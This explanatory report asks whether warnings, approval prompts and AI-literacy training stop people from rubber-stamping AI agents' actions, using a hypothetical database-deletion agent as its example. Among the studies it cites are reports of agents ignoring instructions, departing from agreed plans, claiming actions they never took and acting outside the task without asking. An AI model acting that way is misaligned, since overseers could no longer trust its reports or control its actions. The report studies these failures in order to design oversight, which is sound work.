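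According to the law, a strict duty didn't suit every kind of company and burdened smaller ones in particular. The law now also requires the European Commission to publish practical examples of how to comply, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board to adopt recommendations with common objectives. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* still describes the aim as a "sufficient level" of literacy, but the law's new article doesn't contain that phrase.

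The duty wouldn't require either of the two notices in the database agent. The agent's seller and the rental firm each have to support the AI literacy of their own staff. Article 4 doesn't require the seller to teach the rental firm's employees, although only the seller can change the prompt they see. The rental firm could probably comply with a general course on AI that never mentions its booking database. The reference to people on whom a system will be used gives a careful firm a reason to cover its customers' bookings, but the new wording doesn't specify what the course has to achieve.

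### What education costs, and who pays

Prompts interrupt people, and an agent that keeps stopping is much less useful. Twelve of the IBM developers described a trade-off between reducing risk and the agent's performance. One asked how much to let users do while making sure they don't "shoot themselves in the foot". Interruptions can also save time. Another developer added checks during long tasks so that users wouldn't wait an hour before discovering that the agent had gone in the wrong direction. A plan review could save time for the database agent's users, since correcting the meaning of "old" takes a minute before the job and perhaps a day afterwards.

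Education can also shift blame to the user. Once an employee has clicked "Delete", the company can say that it warned them. One of the IBM developers regarded the agent as a tool and thought the office worker was to blame if it didn't work well, while another said that nobody would want to fire an employee over the agent's mistake. Tomašev and colleagues warn against creating a "moral crumple zone", where a person has no real control over the outcome and is there mainly to absorb the liability. A fair rule for the database agent might be that a click counts as consent only if the notice named the records and stated whether anyone could restore them. If the notice was vaguer than that, the company would be responsible for the deletion.

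A test that unlocks the delete function keeps out people who don't understand it but, like the panel's backup condition, may also shut out small firms. An owner with no database engineer to ask could fail a test that a large firm's administrator passes easily. The company could let the owner use the agent to archive records straight away and practise deletion on a copy. Passing the test shouldn't switch off later warnings, because Cranor notes that experts are more likely to second-guess a warning and may wrongly decide that the risk is small.

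Finally, the same information can help someone who wants to do harm. A dishonest employee who learns from the first-use screen that the agent asks for approval above 100 records can delete the 412 accounts through five smaller, precisely worded requests without triggering a prompt. An employee who learns that the recovery bin keeps records for 30 days also knows how long to hide the deletion. The company can leave the exact trigger out of the notice and count deletions over a whole day, but it has to disclose the 30-day limit because honest users need to know how long they have to recover records. To make deletions harder to hide, it could send a daily summary of them to a second person at the firm, who would have a month to object.

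## Whether warnings and training stop blind automation

In the invented figures for the database agent, fewer than 18% of users changed course after an ordinary notice and about 35% after a specific one. Anthropic's August 2026 announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, gives a measured figure for approval prompts that is lower than both.

### One dangerous command among routine ones

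Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment that repeatedly prompted them to approve commands. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for.

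Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11.5% to 15.7%. The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check refused 89% of the same commands.

Habituation would produce such a drop, but the drop may also partly reflect differences among the testers. Unless the swap was timed at random, those who had already seen 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers from the start.

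Anthropic also looked at ordinary use of Claude Code, its coding agent. Users approve 97% of single prompts, which isn't alarming in itself because most commands are harmless. They reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, so they evidently read some of what it shows them. But users see a plan while they are still deciding what they want, and rejecting one may only mean that they prefer another approach. The 39% therefore doesn't measure how many dangerous plans users would catch, which Anthropic didn't test.

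Sixty-two percent of users have at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer directly. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed.

The study has clear limits. Anthropic was arguing for a new default that replaces most prompts with the automated check, so a poor human score helped its case. The testers had no project of their own at stake, and they might have looked harder if their own bookings could disappear. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual. The study also had no second group with a better prompt.

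For risk education, the study's biggest limit is that the prompt asked for approval without teaching people about the risk. The study measures attention, so it doesn't show whether explaining the danger would have led people to refuse more often.

Paying attention isn't always enough, either. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of trouble between agents and users' files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt displayed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. For example, if a prompt shows only a command to run a script called setup.py, even a careful reader can't tell whether the script deletes anything.

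### How delegation goes wrong in practice

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities and used a language model to find those in which an agent had handled a task in a way its user didn't expect. They found 6,623 such failures. Several of the 23 types would matter for the database agent:

| What the agent did | Share of reported failures |
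|---|---|
| Ignored an explicit instruction | 13.0% |
| Departed from the agreed plan | 11.5% |
| Reported actions it had never taken | 10.3% |
| Did work outside the task | 7.5% |
| Took a serious step without asking | 4.2% |

These are shares of complaints. They don't show how often agents fail, and people may complain most about whatever annoys them most.

The researchers then described the failures to 73 experienced users, each of whom rated five types. Users generally expected the types they considered more serious to be harder to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61). For example, someone notices immediately when an agent flatters them, but may never find out that it switched off a security control. Approval prompts and warnings depend on users noticing a problem, so they are probably least effective against the most serious failures.

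People who had lived through a type of failure rated it as less serious than those who had only imagined it, and were more willing to delegate again. Perhaps they had learned to deal with it. But all 73 people were still using agents, and anyone whose business an agent had ruined might well have stopped and so been left out. The finding is a reason for caution about feedback after a near miss, because an employee who learns that a colleague restored 37 deleted accounts may conclude that accidents are easy to repair.

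After a failure, the most common remedy was to write better instructions. People who had only imagined the failure more often suggested changing the agent's permissions. Changing permissions seems better, since many of the complaints were about agents that ignored their instructions.

Knowing about the danger doesn't seem to make people check more, either. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without looking at it closely, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents.

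The developers reported their own habits, and those who rely most on agents may hear about more incidents, so the result doesn't show that awareness makes people careless. But if awareness alone made people much more careful, the more aware developers would probably have reported more careful habits, not less careful ones.

Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agent wrote, 61% still often approved some type of action without close review. Developers who inspected "diffs", which list exactly what has changed in a file, were less likely to approve destructive commands, or changes to databases and live systems, without close review. A diff gives them something concrete to check, as the list of 37 customers with upcoming bookings would for the employee at the rental firm.

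### Trials of warnings, training and forced reflection

Randomly assigning who sees a warning lets researchers separate the warning's effect from the habits of the people who read it, which they can't do with surveys.

In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) gave 186 medical students three ambiguous cases, each with two plausible diagnoses. After choosing one, students received feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, in favor of the other. Half the students also saw the standard disclaimer, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Students switched diagnosis in 15.9% of cases with the disclaimer and in 15.3% without it.

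The students rarely took the advice, so the disclaimer may have had little reliance to reduce. The trial was also too small to rule out a moderate effect in either direction. Still, it gives companies no reason to depend on a one-sentence disclaimer like this.

Longer and more specific education did better in a health trial. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues analysed answers from 592 Australian adults without a university education who had used ChatGPT. Some watched a short animation about asking it health questions, some saw images with similar content, and a control group saw neither. All then rated how likely they were to ask ChatGPT about various health problems. For higher-risk problems, the average rating on a five-point scale was 3.12 in the control group, 2.69 after the images and 2.42 after the animation. For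 lower-risk problems, the education made no difference.

Risk education should have this effect, discouraging dangerous uses without discouraging harmless ones. But the participants only stated their intentions, and a person with chest pain at night may act differently.

The largest effect comes from research on political persuasion. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 people in total. Warnings about AI reduced its influence on their attitudes and beliefs by 48% (95% interval about 37% to 60%). A specific warning worked no better than a general one, which is some evidence against the idea that notices work because of specific wording. However, general suspicion is enough to resist an argument, while an employee judging a deletion needs to know which of the 412 accounts are still in use.

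General suspicion of AI may do little to protect people from a particular error. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a research review, describes an experiment in which a warning about AI as a source lowered people's general trust in it, but false AI-generated information influenced their reasoning as much as before.

The other result involves much heavier training. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. One group got error-free suggestions, and the other got suggestions with serious mistakes that the researchers had inserted. The second group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. Because every physician had taken the course, the trial can't show whether the training helped, only that it didn't fully protect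 them from being misled.

There is less evidence on forced reflection. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes that when users seem to trust an AI too much, they should be shown reasons it might be wrong. It cites earlier studies in which such counter-explanations reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did. For the database agent, a counter-explanation might be that some customers hire a car only every third summer. No one has tested whether this would stop a busy employee from deleting those customers' accounts.

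Together, the trials suggest that education can change how willing people are to use AI for a risky purpose, but is less reliable at helping them catch a specific mistake. If so, it would be more useful when the rental firm decides whether to give the agent write access than when an employee faces the two-hundredth prompt. This is a guess based on other tasks, since none of these trials tested whether education stops people from handing dangerous jobs to an agent, and no such trial seems to have been published.

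### Phishing training, browser warnings and drug alerts

The best large trial of workplace education concerns phishing, in which fraudulent emails trick people into clicking a link or giving away a password. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, studied 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, an American hospital system. The employees received about one simulated phishing email a month for eight months. In four randomly chosen groups, anyone who clicked the link saw a page of training, which was either general or about that particular email, and either plain text or an interactive exercise. A control group saw only an error message.

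Training lowered the average click rate by 1.7 percentage points, but how convincing the email was mattered far more. Fewer than 2% of recipients fell for a fake password-reset request, while almost 31% fell for a fake message about the vacation policy. The hospital system required annual security training, but employees who had just completed it clicked about as often as those who had completed it many months earlier.

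One reason is that most people didn't read the training. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who had completed an interactive exercise were 19% less likely to fail later tests than those in the same groups who hadn't, although people who finish an exercise may be more careful anyway. People did worse with each additional plain page they completed, perhaps because only those who keep clicking on fake emails see several.

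The hospital's page appeared just after a mistake, much as the database agent's feedback appears after a near miss, and a rental firm's employee has as much reason to close the feedback as hospital staff had to close the page. Users can't simply close a practice test if they need it to unlock the delete function. The test might not teach them much, however, since Ho and colleagues found no overall benefit from spending more time on the training. The agent's users have an easier task in one respect, because phishing emails are written to deceive and the agent's output usually isn't.

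The trial also shows why a control group matters. If the hospital had sent the vacation email in the first month and the password email in the last, clicks would have fallen by more than 90% without any training. Similarly, a company that added a notice to its database agent and then counted fewer accidents could wrongly credit the notice, because its customers might have given the agent easier jobs that month.

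Browser warnings give more grounds for optimism. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) recorded how people responded to more than 25 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome. Users clicked past only about a tenth of Firefox's warnings of malicious or phishing sites and about a quarter of Chrome's. When the browser couldn't verify that a connection was secure, they clicked past a third of Firefox's warnings but 70% of Chrome's. The browsers' users and settings also differed, but the size of the gap suggests that warning design matters.

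Google then redesigned Chrome's warning about insecure connections, making the safe choice a prominent button and the risky one harder to find. Felt and colleagues (2015) report in *Improving SSL Warnings* that nearly 30% more of all users turned back, but that they failed to make people understand the warning. The redesign protected users mainly by making the safe choice easier. The database agent's notice could do the same by making "Archive" the large button and putting "Delete" behind a link.

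The evidence from hospital software is less encouraging. The software alerts doctors when they prescribe a drug that may interact badly with another. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed earlier studies and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of such alerts. Many overrides are correct, for instance when the patient has taken both drugs safely for years. So neither the override rate nor the 97% approval rate for coding agents' prompts measures how often people make mistakes. To judge its own prompts, the company with the database agent would have to find out how many of the approved deletions were mistakes.

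The malware warnings and the drug alerts probably differ most in how often they are right. Browsers rarely show malware warnings, and the warnings are usually correct. Doctors see many drug alerts that don't matter for the patient. This supports rare prompts for the agent, though the studies didn't test the effect of frequency alone.

### Fewer prompts or safer defaults

Fewer prompts aren't enough on their own. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action. Another first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence, such as deleting something or spending money. A model reviewed the actions for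 a third group.

The standing rules cut prompts from 18 to about 11. But people with rules blocked 20 percentage points fewer of the unwanted actions than people who approved each action case by case (the published counts imply about 40% against 60%). Participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", so they still got a prompt for those actions, and then they mostly approved. Perhaps setting the rules made them feel protected.

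Even the 40% is far above the 13.6% in Anthropic's study. Yan's participants saw few prompts, and many of them concerned unwanted actions. The prompts described the action in plain language, and the participants had just judged examples of each kind. Any of these differences could explain the better result. A company could create similar conditions by making its warnings rare and specific, so Yan's study is the most hopeful evidence for that approach, although nothing in the simulated day belonged to the participants.

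The "ask" choices also show a problem with leaving safety settings to customers. If most of them choose to decide later, safety will depend mostly on the company's default. The company could set permanent deletion to "never" and require the customer's administrator to change that setting deliberately, one database at a time.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make them safe. He wants to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. In the PocketOS case, the backups would have survived if the login key had not given access to them, even if nobody noticed a prompt.

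Restrictions, however, make an agent less useful. An agent that can only read records can't do the job the customer bought it for. An undo function limits the agent less, but it doesn't help when nobody notices the damage in time, as with a changed account number, and it can't make leaked data secret again. Users can also switch defaults off, and a quarter of coding sessions start with permission checks bypassed.

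Many users seem to want protections of this kind. When Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade developers to give agents more autonomy, more than half of the answers were firm limits on the agents, visible behaviour or reversible actions.

Plan review is the best candidate for the decisions that remain, since people already reject many plans. Mittal and colleagues suggest letting users see a "dry run" of the whole job before a consequential task. For the rental firm, the agent would carry out the cleanup on a copy of the database and show which accounts it had deleted. But one of the most common complaints in the Reddit posts they studied was that agents departed from the agreed plan, so approving a plan only protects the customer if the software blocks every step that isn't in it. Mittal and colleagues also recommend showing users evidence from the system itself afterwards, such as screenshots,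 in addition to the agent's report.

The company should therefore build the recovery bin, the separate backups and the narrow login key first, since these work even when nobody is paying attention. It should use plan review and a few specific warnings for what only the customer can judge. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. Its tester study doesn't contradict that advice, but a company shouldn't expect reviews to catch much unless they are rare and the reviewer has something concrete to look at.

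### When a release decision counts a warning as a safeguard

A release team that lists "the user must approve every deletion" among its safeguards is making a claim about what users do. At the first trial's rate of 3 in 2,000, the 20 customers in the month-long release would face nine wrong deletions in about 6,000 jobs. How many go ahead depends on how often people refuse them:

| Share of wrong deletions that users refuse | Wrong deletions that go ahead |
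|---|---|
| 90%, the team's guess | 0.9 |
| 13.6%, as in Anthropic's study | 7.8 |
| 5%, as after 50 or more prompts in that study | 8.6 |
| None, because there is no prompt | 9.0 |

If the team relies on its guess, it will believe it has removed nine tenths of the risk when it may have removed hardly any. The real rate for this agent could be better than Anthropic's, particularly with the specific notice. But using a number nobody has measured is a mistake, and an easy one to make, because a prompt is visible, takes little work to build and looks like human oversight in a safety case.

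The false confidence can also lead the team to drop other protections. For example, it might decide that the recovery bin is unnecessary because users approve every deletion. Yet a bin that let customers recover from nine out of ten wrong deletions would leave 0.9 permanent losses even if everybody clicked "Delete" without reading. The team can test most of that claim on copied databases before involving customers, though it would still have to find out how often customers notice a loss within 30 days.

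Customers make the same mistake. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 63% of developers required approval or warnings before risky actions, but 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Only 20% logged or audited what their agents did, so most would have had no record to check afterwards. TechRepublic's *AI Chatbot Warnings May Not Stop Hallucinations, Researchers Say* (2026) similarly suggests that people using chatbots in companies may learn from a label that the system makes mistakes but still act on an answer without checking it.

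Measuring a warning's effect isn't especially hard. The company could ask employees of willing customers to work on practice databases and have the agent propose a clearly wrong deletion during a normal session. A random half would see the vague notice and the other half the specific one. With about 240 people in each group, the company would have roughly a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise in refusals from 14% to 24%. A release to 20 customers may not supply that many users, so the company might need to run the test separately.

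The company should also count how often people refuse safe deletions. Otherwise, a notice that scared people into stopping every job would get a perfect safety score, even though customers would soon turn it off. The company should repeat the test after a few months of use, because the refusal rate from the first week may not last. Until it has results, it should decide on the release as if the notice stopped nobody. After that, it can factor in the measured refusal rate, preferably using the low end of the confidence interval.
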